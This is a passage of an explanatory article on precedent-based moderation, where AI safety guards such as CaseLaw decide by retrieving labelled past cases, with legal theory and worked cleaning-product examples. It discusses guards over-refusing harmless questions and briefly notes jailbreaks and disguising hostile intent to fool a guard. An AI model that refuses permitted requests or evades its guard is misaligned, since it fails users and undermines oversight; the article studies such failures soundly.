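# Precedent-based moderation: AI safety decisions justified by retrieved past cases

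## Past cases as a basis for AI safety decisions

Precedent-based moderation is a method of deciding what an AI system may answer, or what users may post on a platform, by consulting earlier decisions on similar material. An operator keeps a searchable collection of past requests or posts, each with the decision made on it. When a new request or post arrives, a program retrieves the most similar entries and bases its decision on them. A person can read those entries to see the grounds for the decision. The idea comes from common law, the legal tradition of England and the United States, in which courts settle new disputes partly by following earlier rulings.

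A program called a guard makes these decisions. It usually runs alongside a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and checks the user's request, the model's answer, or both. Because the guard is separate, its operator can use it with several models. *SaplingGuard* (2026), a study of safeguards for adolescent users, presents this as an alternative to retraining each model. Guards sometimes let harmful requests through and sometimes block harmless ones. *SaplingGuard* illustrates the second error with XSTest, a 2024 set of innocent questions that models wrongly refused.

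Suppose somebody asks a chatbot which cleaning products must never be mixed. The answer protects people from poisonous fumes, but a malicious reader could use it to produce them. The operator has two past decisions on file. In the bathroom case, it allowed a question about whether it is safe to use bleach with the window shut. In the neighbour case, it refused a request for a mixture of cleaners that would make a neighbour ill. The new request has the same purpose as the question in the bathroom case but shares much of its vocabulary with the request in the neighbour case.

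### Trained weights, written policies and labelled cases

Every guard needs a boundary between allowed and forbidden content, most commonly stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method, in which people collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a policy and train a classifier to separate the two. The classifier is not given the policy and learns only what the unsafe examples have in common. Llama Guard established this approach for language-model guards in 2023, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) lists ShieldGemma, WildGuard and several others that followed it.

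These guards are fast and need little compute, but they are hard to inspect. If one refuses the cleaning question, engineers can't read the reason in its weights. To fix it, they must gather harmless questions about dangerous mixtures, label them, retrain the model and check that nothing else has changed. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this need for retraining or relabelling as an obstacle when platforms change their policies quickly.

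A written policy is easier to read and to change. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the developer's policy and the content to classify, and produces a verdict with its reasoning. A developer who dislikes the refusal of the cleaning question can add a sentence permitting questions about how to avoid dangerous mixtures. But reasoning at decision time takes computing power. In some of its launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of total computing on safety reasoning, and it found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Reading the policy is also not yet enough to predict the decisions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Case as Judge* that a language model may judge the same post differently on two runs of an identical prompt, and that small changes in a policy's wording can flip decisions on unchanged content.

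Lu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, use labelled cases to define the moderation boundary instead. Each case record in their system, CaseLaw, holds the original content, a structured summary, an embedding (a list of numbers used for searching), a label, the rationale for that label, and a threshold for how similar a new item must be for the record to count. In their evaluation, CaseLaw retrieved the 16 nearest records from a store of 40,000. Each record that met its own threshold counted as one vote for its label, and if none did, the post went to a human reviewer. An inspector can open the records that counted as votes. The operator can move the boundary by adding a record, relabelling one or adjusting its threshold, without retraining a model or rewriting a prompt.

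CaseLaw describes its method as "training-free", but this is true only after set-up, because the model that writes the summaries was first trained on 100,000 annotated posts. A policy change can also require many edits. One policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in CaseLaw's test set, which concerned hostility between men and women. At the same rate, a store of 40,000 records would need 8,000 new labels, unless a single change in the mapping from policy to labels covered them all.

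### The legal vocabulary

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) adopts an old dictionary definition of a precedent as a previous case that people may take as an example or rule for later ones. Under the doctrine of stare decisis ("to stand by things decided"), common-law courts must follow certain earlier decisions, rather than only take them as examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* stresses that this holds even for decisions that were wrong when the court made them.

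A precedent's force depends on who decided it. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Painter and Mayer, 2017), a handout for law students at Georgetown, distinguishes binding authority, which a court must follow, from persuasive authority, which it may follow. On a question of Virginia law, a decision of Virginia's highest court binds a Virginia trial court, while a ruling from another state can only persuade it. Retrieved cases are similarly binding, at least collectively, when a guard decides by a vote of their labels, and persuasive when a language model reads them and may decide otherwise.

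Only the ruling on the law in a judgment (the ratio decidendi) is binding, not the judges' other remarks (obiter dicta). Courts seldom spell out the ratio, and later readers can dispute how broad it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail inside. The manufacturer was liable, but the ruling could be read as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure them if carelessly made. The neighbour case has the same ambiguity. Its ratio might be "give no help with poisoning people" or "name no mixture of cleaners that gives off toxic gas", and only the second reading covers the new request. A record that holds only the label "refused" doesn't show which reading is right.

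Even if the wider reading holds, a court could decline to follow the precedent by distinguishing it, which means pointing to a difference that matters. The new ruling must keep the conditions of the old ratio, add at least one more, and still support the old result. The rule "Name no such mixture, unless the person asks in order to avoid it" meets these requirements because it still requires refusing the request about the neighbour. The court cannot rely on a feature that the earlier case already had, since that would imply that the earlier court got it wrong.

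A court overrules a precedent when it openly says the precedent was wrong and deprives it of force. Far fewer courts can overrule a precedent than can distinguish one. England's Court of Appeal, for example, could distinguish a House of Lords decision but never overrule it. In an appeal, by contrast, the losing party asks a higher court to change the result of that party's own case, and the court may or may not overrule a precedent in doing so.

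The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that equal treatment is not a sufficient reason to follow past decisions, especially bad ones, because equality does not require anyone to repeat a mistake. A guard that wrongly refuses the cleaning question every time is consistent, but it is still wrong. Predictability is a better reason. If people can work out in advance how a court will rule, they can plan, and that may be worth living with some errors until a court with the power to overrule corrects them. Unlike a court, the operator of a precedent store can relabel thousands of cases overnight, which makes errors easy to correct but gives users less assurance that past decisions will hold.

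### Finding similar cases and counting errors

Lawyers find precedents through indexes and keywords, while guards mostly use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces from text or images, so that items with similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of two lists' matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

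Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, few of which have a meaning a person could name. This example uses just two, the first for household safety and the second for mixing chemicals. The bathroom case is (1, 0), the neighbour case is (0, 1) and the new request is (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the new request's similarity to the bathroom case is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and its similarity to the neighbour case is 0.8. Retrieval, the search for the closest records, therefore ranks the neighbour case first, and a guard that copied the nearest label would refuse a sensible safety question.

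Thresholds are one remedy. Lu and colleagues set a stricter threshold for cases whose danger is only implicit, so that these cases don't catch innocent posts. If the threshold were 0.9 for the neighbour case and 0.5 for the bathroom case, only the bathroom case would count, and the guard would allow the question. This result depends on someone choosing the thresholds well.

Researchers measure a guard's errors mainly by precision and recall. Suppose 10 out of 100 requests deserve a flag, and the guard flags 12 requests, 9 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Its recall, the share of requests deserving a flag that it caught, is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The cleaning question might be among the 3 false flags. Accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a guard that never flagged anything would be right 90 times out of 100.

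Flagging more content usually raises a guard's recall but lowers its precision, so papers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two. For example, values of 0.75 and 0.9 give an F1 of 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 ÷ (0.75 + 0.9), or about 0.82. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 of 0.829 for the policy-reading guard on a moderation test from 2022, and about 0.79 on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot. For CaseLaw, Lu and colleagues report precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1% across the categories of their own test set. These figures cannot be used to rank the two systems because they come from different test material.

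Two more measures are common in research on guards. AUROC is the chance that a guard gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts (inputs written to get around a system's safeguards) that obtain the forbidden answer.

### From legal expert systems to aligning AI with cases

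*Context Graphs for Legal Reasoning and Argumentation* (2020) dates the first major computer models of legal precedent, HYPO and CATO, to the late 1980s and early 1990s. HYPO covered parts of American trade secrets law and compared cases along dimensions that ranged from strongly favouring the plaintiff to strongly favouring the defendant. CATO arranged simpler yes-or-no "factors" in a hierarchy, so that a program could generate arguments about what a factual difference meant. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) describes a third system, CABARET, as the first to combine rules with cases. It used precedents where a rule contained an ill-defined term. In all three systems, people had to encode the knowledge by hand.

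The old systems defined exactly when a difference between cases matters, which cosine similarity does not. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition formally. A distinction is either a factor that helped the winner of the precedent and is missing from the new case, or a factor that favours the precedent's loser and appears only in the new case. The stated wish to hurt somebody favoured refusal in the neighbour case and is missing from the cleaning question, so its absence is a distinction. The distinction is significant if nothing else in the new request supports the same underlying concern, which here is an intent to harm. If the person had also asked how to keep the fumes from being noticed, the operator could play the difference down.

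Zhang and colleagues then tested six language models on 253 artificial case pairs for each of three tasks. The models were good at the first task, listing distinctions, but in the last task they named exactly the significant ones for only 11% to 34% of the pairs. The scoring was strict, since one wrong factor failed the whole answer, and stronger models have been released since these six, which all date from 2025. Still, the gap between the two tasks is a reason to doubt that a model that can describe how two requests differ will also correctly identify whether the difference should change the decision.

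Outside law, case-based reasoning became a general method in AI in the 1990s. A program using it retrieves an old problem, adapts its solution and stores the result. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington applied the method to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues) proposed collecting cases that experts and the public had judged. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; first posted in 2023) compared decisions based on precedents with decisions based on written rules.

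Caputo, a legal scholar at Oxford, made the fullest argument for taking the comparison with law seriously. He argues that judges and AI models face the same task of extrapolating from past material to situations nobody foresaw, and that both need something more when that material supports several answers. Constitutional AI trains models on written principles, but a principle such as "be just" leaves the model to fill in the meaning from its training data, and outsiders can hardly predict how it will do so. Cases clarify the meaning by showing how the principle applies, and people who disagree about principles can often agree on a particular case.

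He also identifies a weakness in the approach. Following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he observes that any two cases are similar and different in infinitely many ways, and the 2023 proposals gave no method for finding the relevant similarities beyond asking experts. He considers it impractical to supply enough examples for a model to work them out, because the examples would have to cover nearly every possible situation. He proposes combining cases with low-level principles about what makes them similar, and opening those principles to public deliberation. This seems right because, in the cleaning question, two precedents and a similarity score gave the wrong answer until somebody decided that purpose matters more than vocabulary.

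Caputo was writing about how to shape a model's behaviour in general, a broader aim than running a guard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a later survey by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), describes three ways of using law in AI and places case repositories under the one that borrows methods of legal reasoning. It adds that AI systems cannot yet make the complex value judgements that reasoning by analogy requires. A guard can leave many of those judgements to the people who label its cases, but it still has to determine which case applies.

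### Three promises and how to test them

The comparison with courts carries three promises: people can audit a guard's decisions, people can contest them, and operators can update the guard quickly.

A decision is auditable only if the cited cases produced it. A citation alone is weak evidence of this, because a search engine could attach a similar-looking case to any verdict after the fact. A better test is to remove the neighbour case from the store, or reverse its label, and check whether the guard still refuses the cleaning question. A second test is whether readers who have seen the cited cases predict the guard's next decisions better than readers who have not. CaseLaw does well on the first test by design, because the labels of the retrieved cases determine the result. However, the stored rationales do not affect the vote, so an auditor who treated one as the reason for a new decision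 could be misled.

Contestability requires more of the operator than of the software. The person who asked about cleaning products must be able to learn which precedent led to the refusal and argue, to someone who can change the outcome and must respond, that the new request differs from the precedent or that the precedent was wrong. If the challenge succeeds, the person should get the answer they asked for, and the operator should update the case record behind the refusal so that the next person with the same question isn't refused too.

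An edit to the store should take effect within hours, without retraining, and should also apply to similar requests that are worded differently from the new case. Once the operator has recorded the cleaning question as allowed, a question about which drain cleaners not to combine should also pass. The request about the neighbour should still fail however it is reworded, and precision and recall on everything else should not change.

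## Building the store of cases and telling when one case settles another

A guard can follow precedents only after someone has collected and judged cases. In *Case Repositories*, Feng and colleagues proposed a procedure for this and illustrated it with requests for legal advice. They wanted to guide how a chatbot answers as well as whether it may answer, but a guard's store needs the same groundwork.

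### From real questions to judged cases

The researchers started with 33 "seed cases", which are questions that a user might ask a chatbot. According to the University of Washington's project page, they took some from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum, and others from case studies and court cases that an attorney on the team knew. In one seed case, the owner of a mobile game company asks what its legal strategy should include. The company has millions of users across the United States, shows them ads and sells their data.

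Next, the researchers asked 20 legal experts how a chatbot should respond. The experts met online in August 2023, in six groups of three or four. They considered five styles of response: a warning that the question breaks the content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cites relevant laws, and a follow-up question. A style counted as appropriate if the expert had no concerns about a member of the public receiving it.

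The discussions were mainly meant to find out what the experts' choices depended on. For the game company, the experts wanted to know where it operates, whether minors play its games, what kind of data it sells and whether its advertisers also collect data. Feng and colleagues gathered 28 such dimensions from the workshops. Caputo's complaint that the method for finding relevant similarities amounts to asking experts still applies, but outsiders can read and dispute the resulting list.

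Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) reported fully on this work with legal experts in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) summarises their advice that a language model should offer "non-opinion facts", for example about a specific law, and not advise on the user's own situation.

In the third step, the language model GPT-4 wrote variations of the seed cases. Its prompt contained a seed case, one dimension and the number of variations to write. When asked for three variations on the advertisers' role, it wrote one in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company. Such near-identical cases are useful because any difference in how people judge them must come from the one detail that changed. Some combinations of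 case and dimension produced confusing text, so people still have to check the results.

The last step is to ask the public. A crowd worker reads a case with a response in each of the five styles and rates every response from 1 to 5 on three questions: how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. In a separate task, workers correct the machine-written cases, which then go back for rating. This step gives the store its labels, but it is the least tested. Feng and colleagues had not settled how to tell when a case has enough ratings. They published no results from this step, and the project page lists a pilot study's results as still to come.

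A related experiment offers encouraging evidence for judging cases in groups. Kuo, Chen and Zhang (2024) built PolicyCraft, a system that helps groups write policies by working through concrete cases, and tried it in two university courses. Students who used it agreed more on course policies, and supported them more, than students whose system lacked this help with cases. The result may not carry over to a public chatbot, whose users have less in common than classmates writing rules for their own course.

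### What a record needs

A label is enough for counting votes, but a record used to justify later decisions must also describe the relevant facts and give the reason for the decision. The facts should include those that weighed against the decision, so that a later reader can see what the decision-maker had already considered. Caputo notes that lawyers commonly treat a case's holding as the rule for later cases and its facts as an example of how to apply that rule, although he thinks the two are hard to separate. CaseLaw's records meet these requirements because they contain the original content, label and rationale.

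The record should also have a date, because views of the right answer change. In 2023, both the experts and the companies were wary of chatbots giving legal advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), a test of 23 models released since 2023, explains that developers trained early chatbots to avoid legal advice but have since reconfigured popular models to refuse less. A reader who finds an undated refusal in the store can't tell whether it reflects current policy or an abandoned one. The newer practice isn't necessarily better. Attorneys who reviewed a sample of the transcripts found some of the advice dangerous, partly because the chatbots had failed to ask for relevant facts. Where that happened, the best label would have been the experts' fifth option, a follow-up question, rather than "allowed" or "refused".

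Finally, the record should identify who made the decision and with what authority. A crowd worker's rating, a specialist's judgment and the result of an appeal deserve different weight, and a guard can weight them differently only if the store distinguishes them.

Labellers often disagree, and a single label hides this. Suppose ten people rate how appropriate it is to refuse the cleaning question. The average is 3 whether all ten choose 3 or five choose 1 and five choose 5, but the first group is undecided while the second is split between two confident camps. A record should therefore keep the individual ratings and, ideally, each rater's confidence. Feng and colleagues suggest Goldilocks, an existing labelling method that captures how uncertain labellers are.

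The right response depends on the cause of the disagreement. Raters may disagree because the case leaves out a detail and they have made different assumptions about it. Splitting the case in two, with one version for each assumption, may then produce agreement. But raters may also disagree because they hold different values, and no extra detail will change that. According to the project page, some of these differences are irreconcilable. The project relies on a fair process of voting or deliberation, whose outcome the losing side can still recognise as valid. Even so, a case decided by six votes to four is a poor basis for later decisions. Feng and colleagues doubt that cases make strong precedents when people take no firm stance on them or when they lack key details.

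### When a past case forces a decision

Even with a good record, the guard has to determine whether it settles the new request. The safest basis for following a precedent is a fortiori reasoning ("from the stronger"). If the operator refused one request, the guard must refuse any new request that is at least as bad in every relevant respect. Likewise, it must allow any request that is at least as harmless as one the operator allowed.

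The philosopher John Horty made this precise in his result model of precedent. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, state it for dimensions whose values have an order. Let G be a past case and F a new one, and write G(d) and F(d) for their values on dimension d, with higher values favouring refusal. Then:

- if the operator refused G, the store forces the refusal of F when F(d) ≥ G(d) for every dimension d;
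- if the operator allowed G, the store forces the approval of F when F(d) ≤ G(d) for every dimension d.

When no past case meets either condition, the new case is open, meaning that either answer is consistent with the precedents. The decision must then come from another source, such as a written policy or a human reviewer.

Two dimensions are enough for the cleaning-products example. The stated purpose is 0 if the person wants to stay safe, 1 if they give no purpose and 2 if they want to hurt somebody. The detail requested is 0 if they don't ask for a mixture, 1 if they ask which products react dangerously and 2 if they ask for amounts and instructions. The table adds a new request from somebody who wants exact instructions for making a flatmate ill.

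| Request | Purpose | Detail | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom case | 0 | 0 | Allowed in the past |
| Neighbour case | 2 | 1 | Refused in the past |
| Instructions for making a flatmate ill | 2 | 2 | Refusal forced |
| Which cleaning products must never be mixed | 0 | 1 | Open |

The flatmate request scores the same as the neighbour case for purpose and higher for detail, so the guard must refuse it. The neighbour refusal doesn't bind the cleaning question, which has a much better purpose. The bathroom approval doesn't bind it either, because the cleaning question asks for more detail. Once a person has allowed the cleaning question, that decision settles similar ones. For example, the guard must now allow a question about which drain cleaners not to combine, because it also has the values 0 and 1.

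The reasoning depends on getting the values and their order right. "Stated purpose" records what people claim, and anyone can claim to be worried about safety. The model also assumes that a change along one dimension always favors the same decision, whatever the other dimensions are. Van Woerkom and colleagues borrow a counterexample from earlier work: rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. In the cleaning example, more detail normally weighs against answering a request, but if somebody has just inhaled the fumes, more detail in a question about the gas is a stronger reason to answer.

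Adding dimensions makes forced decisions rarer. Suppose the dimensions are independent and each has two equally common values. A random new case is then at least as high as a random refused case on one dimension 75% of the time, on two dimensions 56% of the time, and on all 28 dimensions from the legal workshops about once in 3,000. Real dimensions aren't independent, and few questions involve all 28, but the calculation shows why even a large store can leave most new requests open. With too few dimensions, though, requests count as comparable even when people had good reason to judge them differently.

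### Testing the model on data

A store is inconsistent if its cases require moderators to both grant and refuse the same request. Suppose two people made requests without giving a purpose. One moderator refused to tell the first person which cleaners react dangerously (1, 1), and another gave the second person amounts and instructions (1, 2). The second request was at least as bad as the first, so at least one of the moderators was wrong, or the record omits something they saw.

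Van Woerkom and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are. They treated each row of a dataset as a past case and calculated the share of cases that were consistent, meaning that no other case contradicted their recorded result. In their main dataset, only 8.1% were. That dataset came from research on COMPAS, a program used across the United States to estimate whether offenders will commit another crime. It listed the age, sex, earlier offences and three other features of 5,873 people, and whether each reoffended within two years.

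A few unusual people caused most of the conflict. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. By a fortiori reasoning, nobody with a milder record should have reoffended either, so his case alone determined the result for 4,036 others, wrongly in 1,765 of them. This is more a sign that the model doesn't suit this kind of data than a defect in the model, because reoffending is an event that nobody decides by looking at earlier cases. When the researchers kept only age and earlier offences and replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule, all 907 remaining cases were consistent.

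A moderator's label is a decision, so it should fit the model better than an event does, but moderators who cannot see each other's decisions could still produce many conflicts. Missing information and data errors can also lower consistency. *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset* (2024), by the same researchers, examined the program's own outputs instead of people's later behaviour. The program's recommendations on how closely to supervise offenders were highly consistent, but its risk scores were not, probably because the dataset lacked important information that the program had used. The analysis also found errors in the data. A moderation team could use the same check to find mistaken labels and missing dimensions.

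The order of the values also matters. In a fictional dataset of telephone customers, consistency rose from 59.2% to 95.6% when the researchers changed the statistical method for deciding which values favoured which result, without changing any labels. In another dataset, about a fictional benefit for visiting a spouse in hospital, no method could have worked, because living further away favoured the claim for outpatients and counted against it for inpatients. When the researchers removed the features without a fixed direction and relabelled the cases accordingly, consistency reached 100%. An operator who adopts the model has to make these choices openly, for example by deciding whether a request from a minor favours refusal on every topic or only on some.

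The model also makes a consistent store easier to audit. Van Woerkom and colleagues define a landmark as a case whose result the other cases don't already force, and prove that the landmarks alone force everything the whole store forces. The 907 relabelled cases had only 6 landmarks, and a dataset of 8,124 mushroom descriptions had 23. An auditor could read just the landmarks and know exactly which results the store forces, as long as the dimensions and their order are right.

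The Dutch national police already use forced decisions of this kind to help decide whether web shops are fraudulent. Their support system is based on the a fortiori model and involves a human in the decisions. This setting is promising for the method because the cases left open can go to a person.

### Reasons and distinguishing

The result model uses all the recorded facts but leaves out the decision-maker's reason for the result. Horty's reason model includes that reason. Each case has facts that favour one side or the other, and the decision-maker picks some of the facts on the winning side as the reason. The precedent then establishes that this reason outweighs all the facts on the losing side of that case.

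The reason a moderator records determines which later requests a precedent covers, which a label alone leaves open. Suppose the neighbour case had two facts in favour of refusal, the wish to hurt somebody and the request for a toxic mixture, and one in favour of answering, that anyone can buy the ingredients. If the moderator recorded the wish to hurt as the reason, the guard must also refuse a person who asks how to make a neighbour ill with spoiled food. The result model would leave that request open because it involves no toxic mixture. If the moderator instead recorded the request for a toxic mixture as the reason, the precedent covers people who ask for one without giving a purpose.

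The model also defines when a guard may distinguish a precedent. Under the condition in *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), a new decision respects the precedents if adding it and its reason to a consistent store leaves the store consistent. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2026), in *Rule-based Classifier Models*, explain that when two opposite decisions conflict, the reason for the old decision is present in the new case and the reason for the new decision was already present in the old case.

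If the toxic mixture was the reason for the decision in the neighbour case, this gives the same result as the common-law test. A moderator may allow the cleaning question because the person wants to stay safe, but not because anyone can buy the ingredients, since that was also true in the neighbour case.

Some facts are themselves conclusions. A moderator usually has to infer that a person wants to hurt somebody, because people rarely say so. Di Florio and colleagues therefore use a hierarchy in which basic facts support intermediate conclusions, which in turn support the final decision, and each step has its own rule that can constrain later cases. Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, objects that such models leave out how strongly the basic facts support an intermediate conclusion. For example, an open threat and a sarcastic remark could both lead to the finding "intends harm",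 and the model would then treat the two alike in later cases. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*, dispute this criticism for the versions based on Horty's result model. As a precaution, a guard can store the user's words along with the finding, so that a reviewer can judge how well the words support it.

### Outdated and conflicting cases

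In the basic result model, adding a case cannot correct an error. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that any decision a store forces is still forced after more cases are added. If the operator wrongly refused the cleaning question last year and allows it today, the store contains two opposite decisions on the same facts and forces both answers. Someone has to delete the old record or give the guard a principle for choosing between them.

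*When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) draws on common law to resolve conflicts between precedents. Its model gives every case a date and a court, and specifies how courts rank and which courts are bound by which. An earlier case binds a new one only if it is relevant and comes from a court with binding authority. It stops binding once a higher court, or the same court if it can overrule itself, decides a relevant case the other way. A decision also loses force, at least for the court that made it, if that court overlooked a precedent it should have followed. Lawyers call such a decision per incuriam ("through lack of care"). Where conflicts remain, the latest decision of the highest court prevails.

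A moderation team has ranks too. Suppose a moderator refuses the cleaning question in March, the appeals team allows the same question in June, and a moderator who hasn't heard about the appeal refuses it again in September. When the question comes up again in October, a guard that counted the three records equally would refuse it, two to one. Under the model of Di Florio and colleagues, the appeals team overruled the March decision, and the September decision was per incuriam. The guard ranks below the moderators, so it may not discard the September decision on its own authority. But the appeals team's decision outranks the September one, so the guard allows the question. This works only if the records include each decision's date and the rank of whoever made it.

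Di Florio and colleagues prove that their principle always gives a single answer if at least one binding precedent remains and no two of the highest-ranking ones are simultaneous. They treat cases from the same day or week as simultaneous if a court had no chance to read one before deciding the other. Courts face this problem occasionally, but it would be constant on a platform where many moderators work in parallel. If relevance means a fortiori relevance and every case has a distinct date, any remaining conflict between precedents of the highest rank shows that at least one of them was per incuriam. A conflict in the store is therefore a reason to look for an overlooked record, even if the guard already has an answer.

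Other formal work assumes less about the store. Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, consider it unrealistic to assume that past cases are free of conflict or cover every situation. They represent each case as a set of rules, some of which take priority over others, so that a program can still draw conclusions when rules conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) expresses relevance, dates and court ranks in a single formal language, but it still treats authority as all or nothing, so a moderator's decisions would count either always or never. A platform would probably want intermediate levels, such as a specialist whose decisions bind only on medical questions.

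### Why similarity is not relevance

Most precedent-based guards don't use any of these models. They search for records with similar embeddings, which avoids the need to define dimensions. But closeness between embeddings and a fortiori relevance are mathematically different relations, so a better embedding model wouldn't remove the difference.

Unlike similarity, a fortiori relevance is not symmetric, as Di Florio and colleagues note for their own definition. The refusal in the neighbour case settles the flatmate request, which is worse. If the flatmate request had come first, its refusal would not have settled the neighbour case, because someone might reasonably refuse only requests for exact instructions.

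This problem would remain even if an embedding contained only the two dimensions in the table. Suppose one person gives no purpose and asks which products react (1, 1), and another wants to hurt somebody and asks for instructions (2, 2). Their cosine similarity is (1 × 2 + 1 × 2) ÷ (√2 × √8) = 1, the highest possible value. The second request is worse on both dimensions, but the two lists differ only in length, which cosine similarity divides out. If the operator had allowed the first request, a guard that copied the label of the most similar case would allow the second too.

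Ordinary distance would separate these two requests but ignore direction. The neighbour case (2, 1) is one step from both the flatmate request (2, 2) and a hostile request that asks for no mixture (2, 0), but its refusal settles only the flatmate request. A similarity threshold, such as the one in each CaseLaw record, includes both milder and more serious requests near a case. An a fortiori precedent applies in only one direction from the case, but at any distance, so a refusal can plainly cover a much more serious request that lies outside its similarity threshold.

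A guard that replaces relevance with similarity also makes its decisions harder for users to challenge. When a guard refuses a request a fortiori, the user can see which values it assigned and reply that it got the purpose wrong or that the records omit something important. A similarity of 0.8 contains no claim about the request that the user could dispute. The operator also cannot check the store for contradictions in the same way, because two records with a similarity of 0.95 and opposite labels may be an error, or they may differ in the one word that justifies treating them differently.

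Similarity has a considerable practical advantage, however, because it always finds a nearest case. *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, a Dutch master's thesis, compared the two approaches on decisions about whether people with health problems were fit to drive. A fortiori reasoning left a significant number of cases undecided. Combining the two methods was meant to fill this gap, but the combination matched human assessors' decisions less closely than similarity alone did. The thesis suggests trying the combination on less complex data.

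That result is a reason not to expect better accuracy from formal relevance, though a guard needs to do more than match past assessors. An operator could use embeddings to find candidate cases, then apply the a fortiori test to decide which ones bind. The guard would present the binding cases as grounds for its decision and the rest as suggestions for a reviewer. This requires a person or a model to assign values to every incoming request. If an attacker disguises a hostile purpose well enough that the guard records it as 0, the guard will reach the wrong answer even if it reasons perfectly from the precedents.

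## Classifying by a vote of the nearest cases

A similarity search returns a ranked list of past cases, and the guard needs a rule for turning their labels into a decision. The simplest rule is k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which gives a new request the most common label among the k stored cases closest to it. With k = 1, the guard copies the label of the nearest case, which was a refusal in the cleaning example. A larger k makes the decision depend less on any single case but brings in cases that are less similar to the request.

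Two guards from 2026, CaseLaw and kNNGuard, use this rule. CaseLaw stores tens of thousands of human decisions, while kNNGuard uses 100 examples and compares a language model's internal states as it processes them.

### How CaseLaw reaches a decision

CaseLaw starts by rewriting the post in a standard form. Posts on Xiaohongshu can combine text, images and video, so the system first transcribes any speech and any writing in the pictures. A language model called NoteCap then fills in five fields: evidence, core claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression. The evidence is usually six to eight suspicious sentences or fragments, copied word for word, and the core claim is a summary of about 150 to 200 words.

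Lu and colleagues keep some of the original wording because a summary can lose the phrase that makes a post hostile. In one of their examples, a woman writes that a man slapped her during an argument. The form keeps her question about whether all men are like this and classifies the post as a complaint about domestic violence.

The guard embeds the completed form and retrieves the 16 nearest records. Each record votes for its label if its cosine similarity to the post, s, reaches the record's own threshold, τ. The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one whose voting records have the higher mean similarity wins. If they are still tied, or if no record qualifies to vote, the post goes to a human reviewer.

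Suppose a request retrieves these five records:

| Record | Decision | Similarity s | Threshold τ | Counts as a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | 0.91 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 2 | Refuse | 0.88 | 0.90 | No |
| 3 | Allow | 0.84 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 4 | Refuse | 0.82 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 5 | Allow | 0.79 | 0.82 | No |

The guard allows the request by two votes to one. Record 2 is the second most similar, but it doesn't count because it has a strict threshold. Record 4 counts even though it is less similar.

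If the operator relabels record 3 as a refusal, the vote becomes two to one against the request. Lowering the threshold of record 2 from 0.90 to 0.86 instead adds a vote for refusal, making the vote two to two. The guard still allows the request because the records for allowing have a higher mean similarity, (0.91 + 0.84) ÷ 2 = 0.875, than those for refusing, (0.88 + 0.82) ÷ 2 = 0.85. Either edit can also change the decision on other requests near the same record, so the operator should check those too.

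The thresholds therefore matter as much as the labels. Lu and colleagues set each record's threshold by trying several values on a separate group of validation posts and picking one that balanced the violations caught against the safe posts wrongly flagged. A threshold set this way is harder to contest than a label. A user can argue that the decision in record 2 was wrong or concerned something different, but the record contains no reason why a similarity of 0.88 is too low and 0.90 is enough.

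### Results before and after a policy change

For the main test, twenty expert moderators rated the 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women as safe, low risk, medium risk or high risk. The researchers used 40,000 posts for training and for the store, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

They then added four exemptions to the policy. A post could drop to a lower risk level if, for example, it only expressed sadness about a lost relationship, or if it described one person factually without generalising to all men or all women. Another exemption covered legal information and advice on avoiding risks. This revision changed a fifth of the labels. The posts stayed the same, and no system received information about which ones qualified for an exemption.

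The table shows the average recall over the four levels. Average precision was within one percentage point of it for every system.

| System | Recall before | Recall after | Information about the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% | Revised labels in the store |
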